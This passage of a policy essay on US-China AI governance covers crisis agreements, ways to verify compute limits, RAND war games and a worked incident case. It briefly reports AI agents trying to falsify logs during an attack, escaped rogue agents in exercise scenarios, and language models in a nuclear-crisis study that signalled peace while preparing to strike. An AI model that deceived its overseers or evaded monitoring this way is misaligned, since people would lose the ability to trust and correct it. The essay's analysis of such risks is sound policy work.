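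**Limits on sabotaging data centres.** The same data centre may train an AI model and keep a hospital's records, so sabotaging it could kill patients and provoke retaliation. Even bitter rivals can agree not to attack certain targets. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, including in years when they fought.

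But neither India nor Pakistan thought that the other's power stations would soon make it dominant. A government that feared its rival was about to gain a decisive lead in AI might break a promise not to attack data centres just when the promise mattered most. Supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would oppose a complete ban on sabotage because they want to keep the threat of it. A ban on covert sabotage would also be hard to enforce, since the victim may never learn who spoiled a training run. A ban on physical attacks, and on any sabotage that endangers life, is more realistic, because outsiders can see a bombing and MAIM's supporters would still have milder forms of sabotage available.

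The United States and China could agree in advance on a duty to help each other stop runaway AI agents. If an agent is attacking Chinese hospitals from rented servers in Virginia, American officials may be the only people who can get the servers disconnected quickly. Both countries would want such help, and neither would lose much by promising it. But either government could abuse the agreement by describing a legitimate project in the other country as a runaway agent, or by demanding logs that reveal how a model works.

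After the Chernobyl accident, governments agreed a convention on assistance as well as the one on notification. A state that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help, but it does not have to. The state that asked normally directs the work on its own territory. An AI version might read:

> A government that receives a request listing the times and source addresses of the activity will reply within two hours. If the activity appears to come from its territory, the government will ask the operator to isolate the system and keep the logs. It may refuse to hand over a model, its design or the logs. If it refuses to act, it will say why.

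The text is invented. Each government would need legal power over its own companies to carry out the rule. Of the three rules, this one should be the easiest to agree on, because it doesn't restrict any weapon and either country could be the next victim.

### Whether agreement has to wait for a disaster

In a March 2026 Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues doubt that governments will agree much before something goes badly wrong. They argue that Washington has little reason to restrain its own industry by treaty, and that Beijing cannot accept inspections that open its companies' models to outsiders. A crisis could weaken this resistance, just as the 2007–08 financial crisis led to new international rules for banks. They do not want a crisis, and they stress that poor preparation for one can lead to bad rules.

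They therefore want draft treaties ready before a crisis. Chatham House sets three conditions for these "off-the-shelf" agreements. States must settle the scope and main obligations in advance, the text must be in parts that officials can adapt to the crisis, and existing bodies must be able to monitor or enforce it.

The first condition, settling the main obligations in advance, is the hardest to meet. If Washington and Beijing could do that now, they would already have most of an agreement and would hardly need a crisis to finish it. A more realistic option is for experts to draft several versions of each clause in English and Chinese. Unofficial American and Chinese teams have started by compiling parallel lists of definitions. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* presents this work from the American side.

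A Chatham House paper cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment as an example of drafting rules in advance. In it, governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. A US-led draft had been ready for years, so negotiators could move quickly once the politics changed. The amendment's main purpose was to slow global warming, although the paper describes it as protecting the ozone layer. HFCs do little harm to the ozone layer and had replaced the chemicals that damaged it.

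The example supports having a draft, but it is little evidence about crises, because no sudden disaster led to the amendment. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in 2013 to work together on HFCs, manufacturers were developing substitutes, and poorer countries received money and extra time. Governments were also amending the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that every country had joined and that already had a fund and a reporting system. AI has no such treaty, and its leading companies have no substitute product to sell if governments restrict their best models.

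Chernobyl fits the argument better. Governments adopted the two nuclear conventions in September 1986, five months after the explosion. They could work that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The precedent is still imperfect because the accident happened in one country and nobody suspected an attack. If an American AI agent killed patients in Shanghai, Chinese leaders might be too angry to negotiate, and American officials too worried about liability. The paper notes that disputes over the origin of COVID-19 damaged cooperation.

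The Incidents at Sea Agreement suggests that states may not need a catastrophe before they agree on rules. Collisions and near misses were enough to start talks, although about four years passed between Washington's proposal and the signing. The attack on Hugging Face and the intrusion into the Australian health portal could prompt talks now, at least on the duty to help. Drafts can also become outdated. Horowitz and Scharre observe that governments around 1900 foresaw some dangers of air attack and poison gas but wrote rules that did not fit the weapons armies later used. Someone should revise any AI draft every year or so.

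### What middle powers and the UN can do

Middle powers, countries with diplomatic influence but no AI industry to match the American or Chinese one, are well placed to write these drafts. The Dutch government set up GC REAIM, the international commission that produced *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report on governing military AI. South Korea funded *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Unal and Richard, 2024), which examines the same subject for the UN's disarmament office. China may be more willing to consider a text from the Netherlands or South Korea than one from the Pentagon, although both countries are American allies. When South Korea hosted a summit on military AI in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed the summit's statement, but China did not.

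Middle powers also have forces in dangerous waters. A rule on how Chinese and American drones treat each other would not cover how they treat a Philippine patrol boat. In 2014, 21 Pacific navies, including those of China and the United States, adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea, and its members could add rules on drones without negotiating a treaty. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* notes that the UN's civil aviation agency is already working on model regulations for uncrewed aircraft.

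The UN cannot force either power to accept a rule. China wants it to be the main forum for governing AI, but the United States does not, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. UN bodies could still help without a new treaty. Chatham House suggests that the UN's technology office write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders. Washington and Beijing could copy the wording into their own agreement and leave it open to other governments.

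## Verifying what a rival is doing

If Beijing promised today not to train any AI model above an agreed size, Washington would have no reliable way to check, nor would Beijing if Washington made the same promise. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues analyse several possible agreements and how states could verify them. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, according to IAPS, which contributed to the study.

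A government might want to check four things, which get harder in this order:

1. An incident happened the way the rival described it.
2. A known data centre is doing what its owner claims.
3. The rival is keeping a promise to pause training.
4. No large secret training run exists anywhere on the rival's territory.

An incident is the easiest to check, because a government that reports an accident usually wants the other side to believe it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify logs, so a company needs a record that its agents cannot alter. The company could send an outside body an hourly digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code that changes if anyone edits them. After an accident, the company would release the relevant logs, and Chinese engineers could recompute the code and compare the logs with their own network records. A matching code would show that nobody had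 changed the logs since the fingerprint was sent, but not that the logs were complete.

A government needs access to a known building to check a data centre. To verify a pause, it needs access to every important data centre and some confidence that the work hasn't moved elsewhere. Ruling out a secret training run means searching an entire country for something that may not exist. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board has the broader aim of letting outsiders confirm how developers trained a model, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly. That would mean examining the model itself, which its owner will be least willing to allow.

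### How much a state can afford to show

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that they endanger the inspected state. Sometimes no inspection meets both conditions, so the two sides keep arming even if both would prefer a limit.

One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors looking for forbidden weapons visited the sites of Saddam Hussein's security forces, and American intelligence used the inspections to spy on them. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed some of those forces. Iraq had good reason to think that openness would help its enemies, whether or not it had weapons to hide.

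The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles struck a better balance. For 13 years, inspectors at the gates of a former missile factory could weigh large vehicles as they left and x-ray some of them, but could not go inside. This worked because a missile is too big to leave in anything but a large vehicle. The same checks would not catch an AI model, which is a file that fits on a few portable drives.

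Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors would have to look closely to tell civilian from military uses, and AI is used so widely in the economy and the armed forces that they would learn a great deal about both. By contrast, inspectors can tell a warship from a ferry at a distance. A nuclear power station can serve a weapons programme, but inspectors who enter one learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

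Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. They expect that the AI agency's inspectors would need to see a model's algorithms, training data and uses, and that no great power would show a rival all of that.

Their argument is strongest for questions about what a model is for. Checking a limit on the size of training runs is a narrower task, and inspectors might do much of it by counting chips and measuring electricity use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as showing one side that the other is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make this possible, which would shrink the dead zone.

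Even a list of chips and their addresses could help a rival choose targets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries gather their chips at monitored sites, partly so that other governments could disable the chips more easily if the owner broke the rules. Chinese officials who have read American proposals to bomb their data centres may see this vulnerability as a reason to refuse such an agreement.

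### A cartel to keep military AI recognisable

Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to form a cartel that keeps military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, rather than try to control AI itself. Members could put a cryptographic mark in every military system, run it on special chips or isolated networks, and make its decisions auditable. They would supply military AI only to countries that adopted the same standards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, already puts similar conditions on access to nuclear technology.

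Governments have made weapons easier to distinguish from similar technology before, sometimes without meaning to. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed their long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s outsiders could tell them apart because the missiles sat in hardened underground silos, where they were more likely to survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground.

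Companies might join for commercial reasons. The American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention after facing a potential loss of $600 million a year from being shut out of regulated markets. An AI company that wants to sell to armed forces would have a similar incentive to meet the cartel's standards.

The marks would have a serious weakness, because the makers of a military drone could leave the mark out. An inspector who found a mark would know that the drone was military, but one who found no mark could not tell whether it was civilian. To find out, the inspector would have to examine the software, which would bring back the problem that the cartel is meant to avoid. Special chips and separate networks would be harder to fake, and inspectors could see them without reading any code.

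The cartel would also do little about a decisive AI moment. The system that causes one may well be a general-purpose commercial model, which would carry no military mark. Vaynman and Volpe concede that their plan works only if secret cheating brings small, short-lived gains and if reaching AGI first does not let a state eliminate its adversaries. A government that fears a decisive lead believes neither condition holds. The cartel is therefore better suited to weapons such as drones, where it could help a ship's captain identify what is approaching, than to a race to superintelligence.

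### What each method can detect

The tools for checking compliance with limits on AI development are mostly new. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which argues for government support, traces the field to a paper published in 2020, a month before GPT-3. The ratings in the table below are approximate. An "H100-equivalent" is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

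| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | How a state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and power data | Sites with about 10,000 or more H100-equivalents | Usable now | Disguise the site, put it underwater or split it up |
| Chip accounting | Chips that somebody made but nobody declared | Partly usable now | Smuggling, secret production, false scrap records |
| Gate monitoring and cameras | Chips entering or leaving a known site | Under two years | Use chips that never entered a known site |
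| On-chip mechanisms | Where a chip is and roughly what it is doing | Months for weak versions, two to five years for strong ones | Tamper with the chip or refuse the update |
| Site inspections | Whether chips are present, running and wired for training | Usable once states agree | Delay the visit, move equipment or block access |
| Re-running training | False claims about what declared chips did | Experimental | Train on undeclared chips |
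| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and orders to cheat | Usable now, but unpredictable | Threaten staff, divide up the work or plant false informants |

**Satellite and power data** work best on the largest sites. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. A site of that size needs a substation and large power lines, and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites a tenth as large, but are unsure about those with 1,000 chips. Aluminium smelters use comparable amounts of power, so inspectors might have to visit all of them to check that none hides a data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find underwater or otherwise well-hidden sites. It suggests also checking suppliers' records, since a data centre needs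 many specialised components besides chips.

**Chip accounting** starts at the factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from these factories to a registered site, but they would have more trouble with chips already sold. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. The owners of smuggled chips will hesitate to declare them, since that could expose their suppliers, so an accurate count might have to begin with an amnesty. China also makes its own AI chips, which would not appear in foreign sales records.

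**On-chip mechanisms** could report a chip's location or stop it from taking part in a large training run. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could resist a competent state afraid of getting caught. They knew of no significant progress in the year after the estimate was published. Existing chips have security flaws, and owners can decline to install new software. Beijing is also suspicious of such mechanisms. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shut-off functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. Chinese officials would probably insist on examining any mechanism themselves and on having it installed in American data centres too.

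A simpler way to limit what chips can do is to connect them with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training a large model required chips to exchange far more data than answering customers' questions did. Slow connections would therefore obstruct training but still allow the chips to answer questions. A developer could get around this limit by inventing a training method that needs less communication between chips.

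**Site inspections** can establish whether a suspicious building contains chips. China has accepted inspections in other fields, admitting inspectors hundreds of times under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But in the 1990s talks on a nuclear test ban, it objected to letting governments demand inspections based on evidence from their own spies. For AI, such evidence would often be the only reason to suspect a particular building.

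*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that both sides monitor the gates of known data centres between visits, and rates this as highly feasible within two years. Existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could use them. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear sites. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines each of the agency's tools as a guide for AI governance. A seal should work on a rack of chips much as it does on a drum of uranium, but a model emits no radiation for inspectors to measure.

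**Re-running training** tests a company's account of what its chips did. The company saves a copy of the model at regular intervals during training. Inspectors pick some of the intervals at random, repeat the declared work and see whether they end up with the next saved copy. If 5% of the declared intervals were false, because the chips were secretly doing something else, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one:

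1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

In a training run with 10,000 intervals, inspectors would have to repeat only 0.6% of the work. But they would need the company's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. One solution would be to repeat the work on a sealed computer that both governments had examined and that reported only whether the results matched. Identical training steps can also give slightly different results because of rounding, so inspectors would have to accept small differences, which might conceal cheating.

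**Interviews and whistleblowers** can reveal activity that instruments cannot detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and one industry executive has said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a leading model. If 30 of them stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town, foreign intelligence services could investigate. Iraq shows that insiders can be useful but also misleading. After Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995, Iraq handed over a mass of documents about its weapons programmes. A later defector, code-named Curveball, invented the mobile germ laboratories that Washington cited before the 2003 invasion. As AI systems take over more research, fewer people will know enough to blow the whistle.

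Combining methods makes cheating harder because all the false figures have to agree with each other. If a company declares 40,000 H100s at a site, the chips should draw about 28 megawatts. If the electricity bill implies 60 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment cannot explain the difference, inspectors can ask what is using the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that sites are harder to assess when they mix new chips with older, less efficient ones, or AI chips with ordinary ones.

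### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would use nearly all these methods. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques could kill everyone. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

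| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only at declared, monitored sites |

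These are strict limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Countries would have 120 days to register their larger groups of chips and move them to declared sites, and would then have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips.

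Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing is willing to sign their proposed agreement. Even if they were, the rules for surprise inspections would need to change. A council that initially consists of the United States and China would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes against it. For a council with only two members, a better rule would be to give each country a fixed number of inspections a year that the other cannot refuse.

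The research ban is the most controversial part and the hardest to check, because two people with a whiteboard can make progress unseen. Scher and colleagues say they dislike it too, but that without it more efficient methods would soon make the limits on chips useless. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and monitor researchers, but argue that whoever first built a controllable superintelligence would have far more dangerous power. That may be true, but governments would have the surveillance powers from the first day, even though the danger might never have arisen without them.

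The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem able to advance AI research very far on their own. That is no longer safe to assume if Anthropic's figures for Claude's share of its research are even roughly right. Inspectors would then have to monitor what existing models are doing as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues say this would require more invasive controls, and they do not know how difficult it would be.

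If a country broke the agreement, the others could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military force. They could also use force if they had "credible evidence" that a country intended to begin forbidden work imminently. A false alarm could therefore lead to an attack that the agreement appears to permit.

The early stages of the plan look more achievable. The two governments would exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential AI systems and notify each other before large training runs. The notices would be useful even if the full ban never followed, because a rise in a data centre's power use would cause less alarm if the other side had announced a training run there the month before.

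### How long a breakout would take

Breakout time is how long a state that abandons or evades a limit needs to reach the forbidden capability. Inspectors have to find the violation, and governments have to respond to it, before that time runs out. For a single training run, a rough estimate is:

time = training compute / (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use)

Suppose a state hides 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100. The chips achieve 40% of that speed on average, because they spend time waiting for data. To train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the state would need

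5 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 145 days. With 10,000 chips it would need about four years.

Better methods shorten both times. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a state that starts later can build an equally capable model much sooner:

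| When training starts | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 145 days | 4 years |
| In one year | 48 days | 16 months |
| In two years | 16 days | 161 days |

A state with 10,000 chips would therefore finish training sooner if it waited. If it left the chips off for about 16 months and then trained for 11, it would finish in 27 months, instead of the 48 it would need if it started immediately. Satellites would have no heat to detect while the chips were off.

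Suppose inspectors took 90 days to find a secret training run and governments took another 60 to agree on a response. They would be five days too late to stop the run if it used 100,000 chips. With 10,000 chips, they would have years to spare if the run began today, but only 11 days if it began two years from now.

The real margin could be wider or narrower. The larger cluster is also easier to find, and hiding that many chips would take months, during which somebody might notice. Failed experiments and further training would add time. But progress can come in jumps, as when the transformer design behind today's language models cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would need, and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is only roughly the scale of the largest training runs of 2025.

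The same progress would weaken the limit itself. If training efficiency tripled each year, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would in less than six years match what a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP achieves today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or stop the research that reduces the compute needed for training.

A state could also break out openly, by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips. With a million chips, the 145-day run would take about two weeks. Good monitoring would give rivals immediate warning, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that it might also prompt a state that sees itself losing to make a final sprint. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips, which could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but decided that the extra time was not clearly worth the loss. Slow cables would be a cheaper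 precaution, because a state that expelled the inspectors would first have to rewire its data centres.

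## Rehearsing and running a crisis response

Officials who learn that a foreign AI agent is inside a power company's network may have only hours to respond, whereas inspectors might take months to catch a secret training run. Few of these officials will have dealt with anything like such an intrusion. A rehearsal is an inexpensive way to find out what they would lack in a real crisis.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

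In a typical RAND exercise, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in an emergency. A facilitator, who plays the national security adviser, presents a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players discuss what to recommend. The facilitator then moves the story forward, usually to a worse situation, and they discuss it again. Nobody has to prepare, so RAND can repeat a scenario with different groups. Notetakers record which facts, tools and plans the players wish they had. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

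RAND ran the Two Moonshots game six times. Players first hear that China will spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. Then an American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it calls AGI and asks the US government for help. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that players who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first favoured a more aggressive response. Players who worried more about AI's danger to humanity would have given up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

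Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack on robots, driverless vehicles, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, players learn that autonomous AI agents carried it out and are now spreading around the world and taking over factories. RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found that the players' choices depended on whom they blamed:

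- If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If an AI agent had escaped, they wanted to work with Beijing at once to lock down networks.

Washington could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications. Once they knew AI agents were responsible, they wanted to retaliate. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

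Players were especially willing to escalate in Cyber Surprise, according to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about six sessions in 2025. In the scenario, a Chinese AI system called LING MAO repairs China's networks so quickly that American spies are losing access they have had for years. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telephone companies, as well as Taiwan, where a typhoon is approaching. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but does not prove it. Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the system.

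This seems to conflict with Schneider's war games, in which players who feared for their own nuclear command system did not rush to strike first. The results may differ because a mistaken cyberattack seems much less serious than a mistaken nuclear strike. Players may also propose bolder actions in a discussion than they would take against an opponent who could hit back.

RAND ran its Viral Uplift exercise ten times, with 119 participants in all. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and armed groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* that players wanted better surveillance and early warning of outbreaks more than any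 other capability.

In 2026 RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila published the results of similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each brought together 15 to 20 senior officials, who played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-funded model, for cyberattacks on a huge scale. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes how awkward it was for the officials to act against a company their government had publicly backed. In the second half, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's maker would no longer solve the problem.

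### What the players lacked

Doubt about who was responsible also slowed players in seven later games, in which a Chinese influence campaign exploited Americans' anger about AI and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to act. State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without a clear channel to the federal government.

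Players also lacked technical advice they could trust. In Two Moonshots, they had to judge whether the American company's claim was true. The European officials had only the developer's own account of FlowGPT's risks. Robot Insurgency players noted that most AI experts work for private companies. A government may therefore have to ask the firm that caused a crisis to explain it.

Authority over firms was just as unclear. Robot Insurgency players wanted to shut down infected machines but did not know whether the government could do it, or how it would coordinate with the companies that made and ran them, some of which were abroad. After 26 games on economic disruption, RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* recommended written procedures for dealing with dominant AI firms, from sharing information to emergency intervention. RAND's *Inverted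 Rook* (2026), based on a war game about attacks on American infrastructure during a war over Taiwan, calls for the federal government to decide in advance when it may intervene.

Players in Robot Insurgency said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would make them favour more aggressive responses. But the same uncertainty also led them to ask for a back channel to Beijing in all four runs. Domestic politics can also push players towards force. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes exercises about responding to Russia in which one participant argued that retaliation had to be visible, because Americans would never know about a cyber or covert operation.

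These exercises cannot show how likely a real government is to escalate. Only 17 of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency were current or former officials, and one group of 12 included just one. The designers chose to make AI agents the culprit, so the players' wish for weapons against rogue AI is not evidence that such an attack is likely. A script supplied the opponent's moves, so the exercise did not test whether Beijing would answer a call. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction, and the exercises are most convincing when they expose a gap that someone can check. For example, if experienced officials don't know who can order a data centre offline, the government should establish who has that authority.

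### Managing a crisis: the lessons of Cuba

Alexander George, an American political scientist, set out a widely used list of principles in *Avoiding War* (1991). A government in a crisis should limit both its aims and the force it uses. Its political leaders should keep close control of military moves and slow them down to give both sides time to think. Those moves should match the government's diplomacy and should not look like preparation for all-out war. The government should also leave its opponent a way out that protects the opponent's basic interests.

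Ole Holsti found that as time pressure grew in the weeks before the First World War, European leaders increasingly felt that they had no choice left and that only their enemies could still prevent a war.

President Kennedy followed much of this advice in October 1962, long before George wrote it down. He wanted the Soviet missiles out of Cuba and did not insist on overthrowing Fidel Castro. He kept the discovery secret for six days while his advisers argued, and in that time he went from favouring an air strike to choosing a blockade. A blockade let him show resolve without killing anyone and gave Nikita Khrushchev time to turn his ships around. Kennedy then offered Khrushchev a way out by publicly promising not to invade Cuba and secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey.

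The principles were much less help with events that neither leader controlled. On 24 October, American nuclear bombers went on their highest alert of the Cold War, and their commander, apparently on his own initiative, broadcast an uncoded message about it. Three days later, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot. Another U-2 got lost near the North Pole and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters went after it, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off to protect it.

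The same day, US warships dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, and by some accounts the captain ordered the torpedo made ready before another officer calmed him.

Prepared responses save time, but someone has to be able to stop them. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and his advisers agreed to bomb any anti-aircraft site that shot down an American plane. When a site did shoot one down, Kennedy waited. If the response had been automatic, American bombs would have killed Soviet soldiers the day before Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

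One crisis that ended well doesn't prove that the principles work. A different officer on the submarine might have started a war despite everything Kennedy did right. And because the Turkish bargain was kept secret, most people believed for years that firmness alone had made Khrushchev back down, which distorted the lessons they drew from the crisis.

### What AI changes

AI leaves less time for some decisions, because an AI agent can move from one computer to the next faster than an engineer can read the warning. Breaking Defense reported that after an exercise with technology executives, the US Army began considering whether to let defensive AI agents act with less supervision in wartime. That may be sensible for blocking an intruder, but retaliation rarely needs the same speed, and leaders should be careful not to rush diplomacy to match the speed of a cyberattack.

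George's advice also assumes an opponent who can bargain. An escaped AI agent has no reputation to protect, and it may belong to a company whose government knows no more about it than the victim does. Washington could still bargain with Beijing about stopping the agent, but a concession from Beijing might not stop it.

Forged evidence was a danger before generative AI. In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. Today almost anyone can copy a minister's voice, and AI agents have already tried to falsify logs. A crisis team should therefore call back on a known line, send people to inspect the damaged equipment, and wait for a second source before acting on a recording.

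### When the adviser is a language model

Officials will probably ask AI systems for advice in a crisis, if only because the systems can read thousands of pages in minutes. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders themselves, on both sides of simulated nuclear crises. The models signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack, and reasoned in some detail about what their opponents believed. One was willing to strike first when it judged itself vulnerable.

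The headline result was that 95% of the games went nuclear, but accounts differ on what "went nuclear" means. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats of nuclear strikes. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that at least one model used a battlefield nuclear weapon in 20 of 21 games, and that there were three strategic strikes. Payne's own summary, quoted in the blog post *It's so over*, supports the second reading. It describes nuclear use as nearly universal and says three-quarters of the games reached threats to use strategic weapons.

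The main weaknesses are that the models played only a game, with nothing real at stake, and that no people played the same game for comparison. There were also only twenty-one games. Even if they were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 76% to nearly 100%. Developers have since released newer models.

In 2024 Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues used a fictional crisis between the United States and China to compare more than 100 national security experts with language models that simulated teams of players. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and were strongly affected by changes to the scenario. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. This matters because a model that handles a simulated conflict badly might still give good advice on how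 to prevent one.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that AI will matter most by changing how people think about escalation and risk. No government is proposing to let a chatbot command its missiles, but a chatbot's advice could do harm if a tired official reads only one confident recommendation, and could help if the official asks what the team has overlooked.

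The team could test whether wording affects the model's advice by giving it the same facts 20 times, calling the other country a "rival" in half the runs and a "trading partner" in the rest. If the model recommended retaliation in eight of the ten "rival" runs but only three of the ten "trading partner" runs, that would suggest the wording was influencing its advice. People should also write down their own view before they see the model's.

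AI can also make rehearsals harder to predict, because an AI opponent can surprise players in ways a script cannot. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a July 2026 game in which members of Congress played the US side against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. But a model trained on past operations may be a poor guide to what Xi Jinping would do in an unprecedented crisis. If it resembled the models in Payne's games, it might also teach players to expect too much aggression.

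### A worked case: agents in a power company's network

In this invented case, engineers at a power company in Ohio notice unknown programs taking control of 12 substations at 2:10 on a January morning. The power is still on. The traffic comes from servers in Singapore rented by a Chinese AI company.

#### The first hour

The engineers know that someone or something has broken in and where the traffic comes from, but not whether a person is directing the programs or whether other power companies have the same problem.

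The company's shift manager has the authority to cut remote access and send crews to run the substations by hand. The duty officer at the US cybersecurity agency warns other power companies, tells the White House and sends Beijing a message through the incident channel:

> Since 02:10 Washington time, unknown programs have been entering the control network of a US power company from the addresses below. A Chinese company appears to rent the servers. We do not know who is directing the programs and have reached no conclusion about intent. Please ask the company to stop all activity from these addresses, keep its records and give us the name of an engineer we can call. Please reply within two hours, even if you have no answer yet.

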